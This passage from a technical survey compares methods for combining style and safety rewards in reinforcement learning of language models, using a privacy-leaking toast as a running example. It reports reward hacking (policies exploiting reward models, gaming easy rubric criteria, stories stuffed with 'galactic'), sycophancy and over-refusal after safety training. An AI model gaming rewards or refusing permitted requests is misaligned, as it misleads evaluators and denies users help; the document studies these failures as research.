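Here $\lambda_m$ is the weight on reward *m*, $\eta_\lambda$ sets how fast that weight changes, $\bar{c}_m$ is a moving average of the covariance, and $c_m^*$ is a target that the developer chooses. Safe RLHF's multiplier also adjusts a weight during training, but it depends on the average level of harm and can fall again, whereas COVER's weights can only rise. A reward's share of the total weight can still fall if the other weights rise faster.

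With a high target for accuracy, COVER raised final accuracy on one Qwen2.5 model from 0.358 to 0.435, while the brevity score fell from 0.959 to 0.859. It slowed a gradual decline in a coding task but did not stop the collapse in the summaries. With GRPO, it did no better than equal weights on any of the three models.

Lu and Jiang also trained on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts with a harmlessness reward from a toxicity classifier. The model scored 0.999 both before and after training, so this experiment provides almost no evidence about protecting safety. It does show a weakness in COVER, which raised the harmlessness weight at every step until it made up about 70% of the total. A score that nearly every response passes has almost no covariance with anything, so COVER can't distinguish a safety problem that training has solved from one that training is neglecting.

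### What GRPO loses by adding first

Even with suitable weights, GRPO discards information when it adds several rewards and then normalises the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, illustrates this with groups of two responses and two rewards, each either 0 or 1. In one group the total rewards are 0 and 1, so the better response earned one reward. In another they are 0 and 2, so it earned both. GRPO's normalisation gives both groups the same advantages, −0.71 and +0.71.

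Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), normalises each reward before adding:

$$A_k^{(j)} = \frac{r_k^{(j)} - \mathrm{mean}(r_k^{(1)}, \dots, r_k^{(G)})}{\mathrm{std}(r_k^{(1)}, \dots, r_k^{(G)})}, \qquad A^{(j)} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k A_k^{(j)}$$

Here $r_k^{(j)}$ is response *j*'s score for reward *k*, and $w_k$ is that reward's weight. A reward that gives every response in a group the same score contributes zero. The first group still gets −0.71 and +0.71, but the second now gets −1.41 and +1.41, so training favors a response more strongly when it is better in both respects. GDPO then rescales the totals across the whole batch of prompts. Each group's totals already average zero, so the rescaling doesn't change their signs.

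Normalising each score before adding them doesn't preserve every difference between responses. Suppose a group contains two polished toasts that leak private information and one plain toast that doesn't, with style scores of 1, 1 and 0 and privacy scores of 0, 0 and 1. Every total is 1, so GRPO with equal weights gives all three an advantage of zero. Liu and colleagues use this pattern of scores as an example in which GDPO yields non-zero advantages. The separate style and privacy advantages are non-zero, but they are exact opposites, so with equal weights they still add up to zero.

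### Rare leaks and the toast under GDPO

Normalising each safety score ties the penalty for a violation to how rare it is in the group. If one response in 16 leaks a diagnosis and the privacy score is 0 or 1, the leak's normalised score is about −3.87. If eight of the 16 leak, each gets −1. (These figures and those below divide by *n* in the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues' figures divide by *n* − 1, which gives slightly smaller values with the same signs.)

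The penalty doesn't depend on the size of the failure, though a heavy penalty for a rare leak seems useful. If 15 toasts score 1.00 for privacy and one scores 0.98, perhaps because of slight uncertainty in the judge's scoring, the lower-scoring toast also gets −3.87. When all or none of the responses in a group violate the rule, the safety score gives no signal, as under GRPO.

The table applies GDPO to the four toasts. Bias, toxicity and legality drop out because every toast has a perfect score on them.

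| Response | Normalised style | Normalised privacy | Total: style 0.5, privacy 0.125 | Total: style 1, privacy 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: polished, leaks diagnosis | +1.01 | −1.73 | +0.29 | −0.72 |
| B: plain, safe | −0.40 | +0.58 | −0.13 | +0.18 |
| C: polished, safe | +0.84 | +0.58 | +0.49 | +1.41 |
| D: refuses | −1.45 | +0.58 | −0.65 | −0.88 |

With the original weights, the leak still has a positive advantage and the plain, safe toast has a negative one. Weighting style and privacy equally corrects both signs, though training then discourages the refusal more strongly than the leak.

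With the style weight at 0.5, the leaking response's advantage turns negative once the privacy weight exceeds about 0.29, whereas 0.19 was enough under GRPO's plain sum. The plain sum gave privacy extra influence because the privacy scores in this group vary more than the style scores. Normalising the scores separately removes that extra influence.

Equal weights aren't safe either, so GDPO doesn't replace a gate. Suppose two of four toasts leak private information, and one of those two is well written while the other three toasts are equally plain. The well-written toast has a normalised privacy score of −1 and a normalised style score of +1.73. Its total is +0.73, so training would reinforce the leak.

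### Results for GDPO

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on tool calling, mathematics and coding, none of which included a safety reward. In tool calling, models were rewarded for making correct calls and using the required format. In mathematics, they were rewarded for answering correctly and keeping the response to at most 4,000 tokens. All figures in the table are percentages, and mathematics accuracy is measured on AIME, a competition-level test.

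| Task and model | Accuracy: original / GRPO / GDPO | Correct format or length: original / GRPO / GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.9 / 30.2 / 32.8 | 4.7 / 76.3 / 80.7 |
| Tools, Qwen2.5-3B | 31.9 / 39.2 / 40.9 | 58.4 / 81.6 / 82.2 |
| Mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8 / 23.1 / 29.4 | 8.5 / 89.2 / 93.5 |
| Mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4 / 50.2 / 53.1 | 14.4 / 97.9 / 99.8 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 63.7 / 54.6 / 56.9 | 28.7 / 97.5 / 99.9 |

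GDPO beat GRPO on both measures in every row. Both methods still lost some accuracy on AIME compared with the original models, because the length limit competes with getting hard problems right. On easier mathematics tests the gaps were smaller, and GRPO was sometimes slightly more accurate. With three rewards for code, the two methods passed about as many tests, but GDPO produced fewer bugs and usually fewer overlong answers.

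Liu and colleagues also tested two ways to make the 7-billion-parameter model put accuracy before brevity. They first reduced the weight on length. At weights of 0.75 and 0.5, the share of overlong answers on AIME barely changed, and it rose clearly only at 0.25. They then tried a gate, which gave credit for length only when the answer was correct. With this gate, GDPO reached 57.7% accuracy on AIME, above the original model, while 12.3% of answers exceeded the length limit. GRPO with the same gate reached 53.3%, with 29.2% over the limit, so the combination of the gate and GDPO's normalisation worked best.

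A similar gate for open-ended requests would reward style only when a response passes the safety check. The two cases differ because correctness was the harder of the two objectives in mathematics, while a policy can pass a safety check simply by refusing.

### Overlapping scores count extra

GDPO gives each reward the same spread but ignores correlations between them. Suppose the toxicity and bias scores each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Each score's covariance with their sum is then 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. If the developer adds a privacy score with the same variance and no correlation with the other two, its covariance with the new total is only 1. By Lu and Jiang's rule, a small step would improve the toxicity and bias scores almost twice as fast as the privacy score, although all three have the same weight.

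Real safety labels overlap in this way. PKU-SafeRLHF's labels for economic crime and white-collar crime have a correlation of 0.55, which would give each a covariance of 1.55 with their sum. A developer may want to penalize a remark that is both abusive and discriminatory more heavily than one that is only abusive. But adding another overlapping dimension also reduces privacy's relative influence, which the developer may not have intended.

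A technique called whitening reduces this double counting. It transforms the normalised scores so that they are no longer correlated, and then adds them:

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathbf{\Sigma}^{-1/2}\mathbf{A}, \qquad A = \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k z_k$$

**A** lists a response's normalised scores and **Σ** is the matrix of correlations between them. In the example, whitening reduces the covariance with the total from 1.8 to about 1.34 for both toxicity and bias, and leaves it at 1 for privacy. This reduces the effect of the overlap between toxicity and bias but doesn't remove it.

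### RDPO and LongCat-Flash

In *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) used whitening to train LongCat-Flash, a language model from the Chinese company Meituan. Their method, RDPO, also replaces GDPO's normalisation, which can let one unusual response dominate a group's advantages.

RDPO sorts the group's scores for each reward and measures the gap between neighbouring responses:

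$$\mathrm{gap}_j = \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{|r_{j+1} - r_j|}{\beta\,\sigma_{\mathrm{global}}}\right)$$

The logarithm shrinks large gaps much more than small ones. $\sigma_{\mathrm{global}}$ is the range of the middle half of that reward's scores in the whole batch, and β controls how strongly the formula compresses the gaps. RDPO spaces the responses in proportion to the compressed gaps and maps their positions onto a bell curve. It then whitens the results with correlations averaged over recent steps, using only the rewards that apply to the task.

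Bai and colleagues did not include a safety reward, and adding one could make the formula divide by zero. If more than three-quarters of the responses in a batch have a perfect privacy score, the middle half of the scores are identical, so their range is zero. A developer would have to set a minimum value for $\sigma_{\mathrm{global}}$ to prevent this.

For general writing, the rewards were a preference model's score, a rubric and length. The preference score covers fluency and coherence, which are matters of style, but also completeness. RDPO still needed gates. Failing an essential criterion sets the rubric reward to zero, and a rubric reward below 0.5 caps the preference score at the same value, so good prose can't make up for a serious failure on the rubric.

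The researchers first compared the methods on a smaller model from the same family:

| Training | Instruction following (IFEval) | Hard prompts (Arena-Hard) | Creative writing (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.64 | 12.90 | 30.10 |
| GRPO | 76.52 | 13.30 | 26.10 |
| GDPO | 78.56 | 14.00 | 24.00 |
| GDPO with the new normalisation only | 81.70 | 12.30 | 27.50 |
| GDPO with whitening only | 81.33 | 13.80 | 25.20 |
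| RDPO (both changes) | 83.55 | 14.40 | 21.50 |

RDPO was best at following instructions and worst at creative writing, where every trained model scored lower than the original model. Each of the two changes helped creative writing on its own, but together they hurt it, which is hard to explain and may be partly chance.

On LongCat-Flash, RDPO scored 87.63% on WritingBench, compared with 84.12% for GRPO, and 89.0% on Arena-Hard's creative prompts, compared with 82.5%. Instruction following improved by about one point on IFEval, and results for reasoning and coding were mixed. Bai and colleagues did not train LongCat-Flash with GDPO, so RDPO's lead could come from normalising each reward separately, as GDPO already does, rather than from whitening.

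### When whitening reverses a score

Olaleye, Meribe and Adepoju (2026) tested whitening directly against GDPO in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*. Their method, WAS-PO, normalises each reward across the whole batch rather than within each group, and then applies whitening. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to call software tools using two, three or four rewards, again without a safety reward. They compared the methods by training reward, which is the weighted total of the rewards during training, and by accuracy on new prompts.

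| Rewards | Training reward: GRPO / GDPO / WAS-PO | Accuracy on new prompts: GRPO / GDPO / WAS-PO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, format | 0.986 / 0.985 / 0.970 | 0.479 / 0.474 / 0.457 |
| Accuracy, format, length | 1.013 / 1.089 / 1.130 | 0.397 / 0.446 / 0.438 |
| Accuracy, format, length, structure | 1.116 / 1.257 / 1.306 | 0.519 / 0.516 / 0.486 |

With three or four rewards, WAS-PO earned more training reward than GDPO in every paired run, but it wasn't more accurate on new prompts. Olaleye and colleagues don't recommend it for improving accuracy. They also can't attribute the higher training reward to whitening, because they changed the normalisation at the same time. One explanation they suggest is that GDPO magnifies tiny differences in length within a group, much as it would magnify the 0.98 for privacy. Their results also weaken the case for GDPO, which was clearly more accurate than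 GRPO only with three rewards.

Whitening has a more serious problem when two rewards are closely correlated and have different weights. If the weights are *a* and *b*, with *a* larger, the reward with weight *b* starts to count negatively once the correlation exceeds

$$\rho^* = \frac{2ab}{a^2 + b^2}$$

The policy then gets more reward by lowering that score. With weights of 1 and 0.5, the reversal starts at a correlation of 0.8. If these were the weights for toxicity and bias, then at a correlation of 0.9 training would favour the more biased of two equally toxic responses.

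The researchers saw such a reversal when they trained the model on mathematics problems. Accuracy had a weight of 1 and the required answer format had a weight of 0.3, so the threshold was 0.55. A gate gave credit for format only when the answer was correct, which raised the correlation between the two rewards to about 0.98 early in training. The format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising, as the policy learned to give correct answers in the wrong format. Under GDPO, both rewards rose.

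So gates can interfere with whitening. Suppose the developer of the toast model keeps the product of style and safety as one reward, with a weight of 0.5, and adds the privacy score as another, with a weight of 0.125. In the group of four toasts, the two rewards have a correlation of about 0.70, which is above the threshold of 0.47, so privacy would get a negative weight. The leak's total would still be negative because of the gate, but the privacy score would weaken the penalty. A developer who whitens safety scores should check for negative weights. Olaleye and colleagues suggest setting them to zero, though they haven't tested this.

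### Mixing policies in place of rewards

All these methods decide how much each reward counts before they update the policy. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes PRISM, which trains a separate policy for each reward and combines the policies when generating text. To save memory, the policies share one language model, and each has its own learned prefix, a set of numbers that steers the model towards that policy's behaviour. PRISM also trains a negative policy to imitate responses that score badly on any reward.

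A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and higher logits mean higher probabilities. PRISM combines the logits as

$$z = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \alpha_k z_k^{+} - \gamma z^{-}$$

$z_k^{+}$ comes from the policy for reward *k*, and $z^{-}$ comes from the negative policy. The weights $\alpha_k$ must add up to 1 + γ. A developer can change them without retraining the model.

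Suppose a toast must mention either the neighbour's illness or their garden. The style policy gives the illness a logit of 3 and the garden 2, the safety policy gives them −2 and 2, and the negative policy gives them 2 and 0. With weights of 0.55 each for style and safety and γ = 0.1, the combined logits are 0.35 for the illness and 2.2 for the garden, so the illness has a probability of about 14%. If the developer changes the weights to 0.9 for style and 0.2 for safety, that rises to about 48%. PRISM still uses a weighted sum, though of logits, and has no gate, so a developer using it for safety would need to set a minimum safety weight.

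Liang and colleagues included a safety reward when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on the Alpaca dataset for helpfulness and harmlessness, but they did not score style separately. Higher scores are better for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Training | Alpaca: helpful / harmless | HH-RLHF: helpful / harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF: helpful / harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, sum of rewards | 3.03 / 3.49 | 3.03 / 4.03 | 4.79 / 6.34 |
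| GRPO, product of rewards | 3.02 / 3.48 | 3.02 / 4.03 | 4.79 / 6.34 |
| GDPO | 2.95 / 3.44 | 3.03 / 4.02 | 4.79 / 6.33 |
| PRISM | 3.17 / 3.65 | 3.14 / 4.15 | 4.86 / 6.36 |

PRISM had the highest score in every column, but its lead was small, especially on PKU-SafeRLHF, and the table has no error estimates. The other three methods scored almost the same. This is the only direct comparison here of a sum, a product and GDPO on helpfulness and safety, and it gives no reason to prefer any of the three over the others. Alpaca consists mostly of ordinary requests, for which a helpful answer is usually also harmless. The choice of method would matter more for prompts where helpfulness and safety conflict.

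PRISM improved more on science questions that had to be answered in a required format. With DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, its overall score was 62.7, compared with 45.0 for GDPO, but with Qwen2.5-3B it led the best alternative by only 0.6 points. The paper reports a lead of 8.0 points for a third model, but one of the averages used to calculate that lead doesn't match its components. Recalculating the average reduces the lead to about 2.6 points.

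Separating the policies also explains only part of the improvement. In the tool-calling experiments, replacing the separate positive policies with a shared one lowered accuracy from 36.2% to 34.4%, and removing the negative policy lowered it to 34.8%. PRISM needs more computation than an ordinary policy because the model must process each token once for every reward and once more for the negative policy. With one style score and four safety dimensions, it would need six times as much, both in training and in use.

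## How separated rewards still fail

Changing how scores combine can't fix a score that the policy has learned to exploit, or a safety check that passes the wrong responses. Several studies from 2026 describe systems that separated one quality from another and still failed. Most concern helpfulness, factual accuracy or clinical judgement, so they apply to style and safety mainly by analogy.

### A length penalty that made answers overconfident

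A developer can penalize one habit of style, such as writing too much, but the policy can still exploit any other feature that the reward model scores highly. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) uses its title as the term for cases where correcting one bias pushes the policy towards another.

They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, using GRPO and a preference reward model with a length penalty:

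$$\tilde{R}(x,y) = R_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n_{\mathrm{tok}}(y)}{100}$$

$R_{\mathrm{RM}}$ is the reward model's score for response *y* to prompt *x*, $n_{\mathrm{tok}}$ is the number of tokens in the response, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The experiments used λ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four runs for each. At λ = 8, cutting 34 tokens from a response lowers its penalty by 2.72 points.

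| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The length penalty shortened responses as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at the original model's level, so reinforcement learning alone wasn't the cause. Lamparth and colleagues point out that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models treat the absence of hedging as confidence. This explains the rise in confidence better than it explains the fall in accuracy, which was much larger. Shorter responses may have left the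 model less text in which to work out an answer.

Length is also linked to sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. The researchers examined 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty could favour them. But sycophancy didn't change significantly in the training experiment.

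Developers often test a correction like this on a fixed set of responses, but the trained policy writes different ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such a test can't show whether the correction worked. They construct four cases that have identical test results and differ only in the policy that training starts from. In the first case, quality improves cleanly. In the second, quality improves but another bias grows. In the third, another bias grows and quality doesn't improve. In the fourth, the correction goes too far and lowers quality. Even knowing the true quality of every test response wouldn't help distinguish these cases.

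They also re-examined a published length correction using five reward models. Across a set of general instructions, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, four of the reward models ended up favouring shorter ones, and in three of those the correlation was stronger than before the correction. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so the correlation within each prompt matters more for training.

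The researchers recommend using the corrected reward in a short training run, or to choose the best of several responses, with at least two starting models, and then measuring correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy in the new responses. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with all the evidence needed to show that it had removed a bias rather than moved it to another feature. Even all these measurements can only detect a shift to a feature that someone thought to measure. A developer who penalises flowery toasts, for example, would also need to check whether the policy has started opening with apologies that mislead the privacy judge.

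### Choosing the best response that passes a check

Best-of-*N* selection uses separate scores without training the policy. The model writes *N* responses, a safety check discards those that fail, and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one that remains. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) defines safety hacking as selecting a response that passes the check but is actually unsafe. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the check sometimes passes unsafe responses by mistake and the reward model gives those responses higher scores.

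Suppose *a* is the probability that a response is safe, passes the check and scores above some level, and *b* is the probability that a response is unsafe, passes anyway and scores above the same level. The probability of selecting an unsafe response is then at least

$$(1-a)^N - (1-a-b)^N$$

This is the chance that none of the *N* responses is a high-scoring safe one but at least one is a high-scoring unsafe one.

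In the toast example, suppose 1% of toasts leak the diagnosis but wrongly pass the privacy check, while the rest are safe and pass. The table shows how often the selected toast leaks the diagnosis. In the last column, 1% of toasts are safe and score higher than any leaking toast, and every leaking toast scores higher than the remaining safe ones.

| Toasts written (*N*) | Random choice among those that pass | Every leak outscores every safe toast | A few safe toasts outscore every leak |
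|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 9% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% | 23% |
| 500 | 1% | 99% | 0.7% |

The check's error rate is 1% throughout, but writing more toasts makes it more likely that the check wrongly passes at least one leak. If leaks have the highest style scores, a single one that passes will get the highest reward. If a few safe toasts score even higher, the risk rises at first, then falls as those toasts become likely to appear. A low error rate therefore doesn't guarantee a low risk, because the risk also depends on which responses get the highest rewards.

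Wachi and colleagues tested this with 714 prompts from benchmarks of harmful requests and 256 responses to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used Llama Guard 3 as the safety check and the HarmBench classifier to judge which responses were actually unsafe. With the Beaver reward model from Safe RLHF, 9.1% of selected responses were unsafe when *N* was 1 and 13.4% when *N* was 256. With the same responses and safety check but the Skywork reward model, the share fell to 6.8% when *N* was 256.

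In 1.6% of cases at *N* = 256, the only responses that passed the check were unsafe, whichever reward model made the selection. The difference between the reward models came from cases where both safe and unsafe responses passed. Beaver selected an unsafe response in 11.7% of cases, and Skywork did so in 5.3%.

One possible reason is that Safe RLHF trained Beaver's reward model on helpfulness alone and left harm to a separate cost model, while Skywork may have learned some safety from general preferences. If so, separation has a drawback here, because a quality score that ignores safety can't compensate for the safety check's mistakes. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and it concerns helpfulness and safety, not style. The HarmBench classifier was also one of the guard models that missed more harmful content when that content appeared in stories.

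The researchers' remedy is to pick at random among the responses that pass the check, rather than always taking the highest-scoring one. The method favours higher rewards but limits how far the choice can concentrate on a few responses, which caps the risk however large *N* becomes. It can't remove unsafe responses that have already passed the check, and with Skywork it did slightly worse than ordinary selection, choosing unsafe responses 8.7% of the time. A more accurate check or a better reward model may therefore help more.

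Reinforcement learning also favours high-scoring responses, so a gate with similar errors could cause a similar problem in training. Wachi and colleagues analysed only selection from independently written responses. The effect could be larger when the scores also change the policy.

### When easy criteria pay as much as hard ones

A detailed rubric can fail even if every criterion is judged correctly. In the medical experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the weighted sum gave each criterion a fixed share of the reward regardless of difficulty, and the policy gained points on easy criteria while its advice became less appropriate.

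The researchers' alternative, ProRubric, gives credit for a group of related criteria only if they all hold. Suppose criterion *i* belongs to group *k*, the policy satisfies it with probability $p_i$, and the group has a share $W_k$ of the total weight. If the criteria are independent, the expected reward rises with $p_i$ at the rate

$$W_k \prod_{j \neq i} p_j$$

where the product covers the other criteria in the group.

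Suppose one group contains an emergency decision, which the policy gets right 20% of the time, and a reminder to drink water, which it includes 50% of the time. Each has a 0.1 share of the reward. Under a weighted sum, improving either one by 50 percentage points adds 0.05 to the expected reward. If the policy gets the combined 0.2 only when both hold, improving the reminder by the same amount adds 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.02, while improving the decision adds 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. Once the policy always includes the reminder, the same improvement in the decision adds 0.1.

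ProRubric divides each rubric into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where the patient should go. A language model rewrites each group as one description and adds a failure clause that cancels the group's credit for errors such as delaying urgent care.

Before training the model, the researchers checked these incentives by editing its answers to 300 clinical cases. The table shows how each edit changed the reward.

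| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved each reward by about one point, so changes of that size mean little. Under the weighted sum, an answer that lost its most important advice and gained one medical term could still score well above the original.

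The next table compares the rewards on the 4-billion-parameter model, using the same measures of appropriateness and rubric coverage as before.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
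| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| One overall rating from the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |

ProRubric recovered 10.8 points of appropriateness without losing coverage. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it scored 45.8 for appropriateness, compared with 29.5 for the weighted sum. But partial credit and a single overall rating did about as well, so the all-or-nothing rule doesn't explain the gain. None of these three methods scores each criterion alone and adds up the results.

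ProRubric still adds its groups' scores together, so a high score in one group can make up for failing another. This may be why its policy still wrote much longer answers than the original model, about 9,800 characters compared with 3,000, and why those answers were less appropriate than the original model's. If a developer put the privacy rule in one group and style in another, a polished toast that leaked private information could earn credit for its style.

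The weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. The researchers don't know why writing was different. The increase suggests that a weighted sum may be adequate for qualities of good prose.

### Beam: safer after training, but less willing to help

Treating harmful and harmless requests separately doesn't prevent over-refusal either. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection describes how it trained Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. It trained one version mainly for coding, reasoning and similar tasks, and another for safety and alignment. It then combined them through distillation, in which a model learns to match its teachers' behaviour.

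During reinforcement learning, an LLM judge gave the safety version a pass or a fail on each safety task. A response to a harmless request passed if it answered. A response to a harmful request passed if it refused or pivoted. Pivoting means giving useful help with a different goal, such as preventing the harm.

The judge was context-aware, and received different information for each kind of task:

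- For a single request, it saw the request and the response.
- For a longer conversation, it also saw the earlier turns.
- For a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safety training, it saw the harmful request that the prompt disguised.
- For a task with software tools, it saw the earlier turns and the unsafe action that the model should avoid.

This addresses one weakness of judges that see only the response, but it didn't prevent a trade-off. The table shows changes relative to the model's earlier rates, not percentage points.

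| Stage | Refusing or pivoting on harmful requests | Complying with harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | +8.3% | −10.5% |
| Distillation | −4.4% | +9.9% |

If each change is relative to the stage before it, results improved by a net 3.5% on harmful requests and declined by a net 1.6% on harmless ones. Distillation therefore undid most of the over-refusal and about half of the safety gain.

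The training mix may have contributed, because it contained five harmful tasks for every harmless one. Kim and colleagues found with TARS that a larger share of harmful prompts made a policy both safer and more likely to refuse. Distillation may have reversed the pattern because the other teacher was more willing to answer. Both explanations are conjecture. Model size also mattered. In an earlier comparison with the same data and method, increasing the safety version from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters nearly halved over-refusal, while its pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1%.

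In Reflection's own evaluation, the finished model refused or pivoted on 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. It complied with 87.7% of clearly harmless requests and only 70.8% of sensitive but permissible ones. The refusal or pivot rate was 87.8% for privacy violations, 89.5% for hate speech and harassment, and 91.6% for illegal activities.

The evaluation counts any attempt to answer a harmful request as a failure, even if the response withholds the dangerous details. The training judge used a similar rule, which discourages the safe partial answers that OpenAI's safe-completions method was designed to reward. On 600 responses that people also labelled, the evaluation judge agreed with the majority 91.5% of the time. The remaining disagreements count in full under a pass-or-fail reward, because a single wrong label turns a pass into a fail.

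### Dynalize: finding bad habits during training

A rival approach keeps one general reward and adds penalties when problems appear. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, call their version Dynalize. Its reward at training step *t* is

$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda \sum_{j \in B_t} h_j(x,y)$$

$r_{\mathrm{RM}}$ is the preference reward model's score, $B_t$ is the current list of penalties, and $h_j$ is 1 if the response has bad habit *j* and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers set λ to 0.5.

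Every five training steps, Dynalize has a language model read 32 recent responses, look for bad habits among the high-scoring ones and propose a penalty. A smaller model then checks every new response for all the penalized habits. Dynalize drops the penalty for a habit if the sampled responses no longer show it.

Baldo and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to write short stories, using a reward model that had learned from people's preferences between stories. They measured quality with EQ-Bench, a separate creative-writing test scored from 0 to 100.

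| Training | Best EQ-Bench score | Final EQ-Bench score | Reward model's score late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

When training used the reward model alone, quality peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Dynalize found and penalised 15 habits, including excessive length, sentimental epilogues and opponents who change sides after one short speech. Some of these habits concern style and others plot, so the result is about writing quality as a whole, and the experiment didn't measure safety.

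The language model that proposed the penalties, GLM 5.2, also scored the EQ-Bench stories, so the results may partly reflect its own preferences. The researchers found a similar advantage in an experiment on clinical counselling, where two other judges agreed with GLM 5.2's verdict, but they did not report the same check for the stories.

They also tried to repair the counselling reward model by retraining it with about 15,000 new comparisons that targeted the habits Dynalize had found. Its test accuracy hardly changed, rising from 78.5% to 78.6%, and the policy exploited it again, mostly through different habits. This resembles the shift from length to confidence in the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues. Penalties that change during training can adapt to such shifts, but only after the new habit has appeared.

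That delay is a serious weakness for safety. Dynalize samples two responses to each of 16 prompts and accepts a new penalty only if the habit appears for at least two prompts. If 1% of responses leaked private information, independently of the prompt, only about 4% of samples would meet that condition. Dynalize could also drop the penalty for a rare leak whenever a sample contained none. And because the penalty is subtracted from the reward model's score, a leaking response would still score highest if the reward model rated it more than half a point above the alternatives. Dynalize is better suited to unexpected stylistic habits than to a safety boundary that the developer already knows about.

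### What more judges and thresholds cost

The Dynalize experiments scored 512 responses per training step. A developer using five separate judges, one for style and one for each of four safety dimensions, would make 2,560 calls per step, or 512,000 over a 200-step run. Dynalize checks every penalty in one call per response, which would take 102,400 calls for the same run. But using a single call makes errors more likely to occur together, since an apology that misleads the judge could affect all its verdicts.

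False alarms also accumulate. If a response must pass four safety gates that each wrongly fail 3% of safe responses, about 11% of safe responses lose their reward, assuming the errors are independent. Refusals rarely trigger these alarms, so the policy may learn to refuse more often, as it did with Qwen3Guard's guard-only reward. Loosening the thresholds reduces false alarms but lets more harmful responses through, and setting each threshold requires its own labelled examples. The developer also has to repeat the tests during training, because a judge that worked on the original model's responses may fail on the trained policy's.

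These costs are easier to justify for a privacy rule, where a missed leak can harm someone, than for a dislike of sentimental endings.
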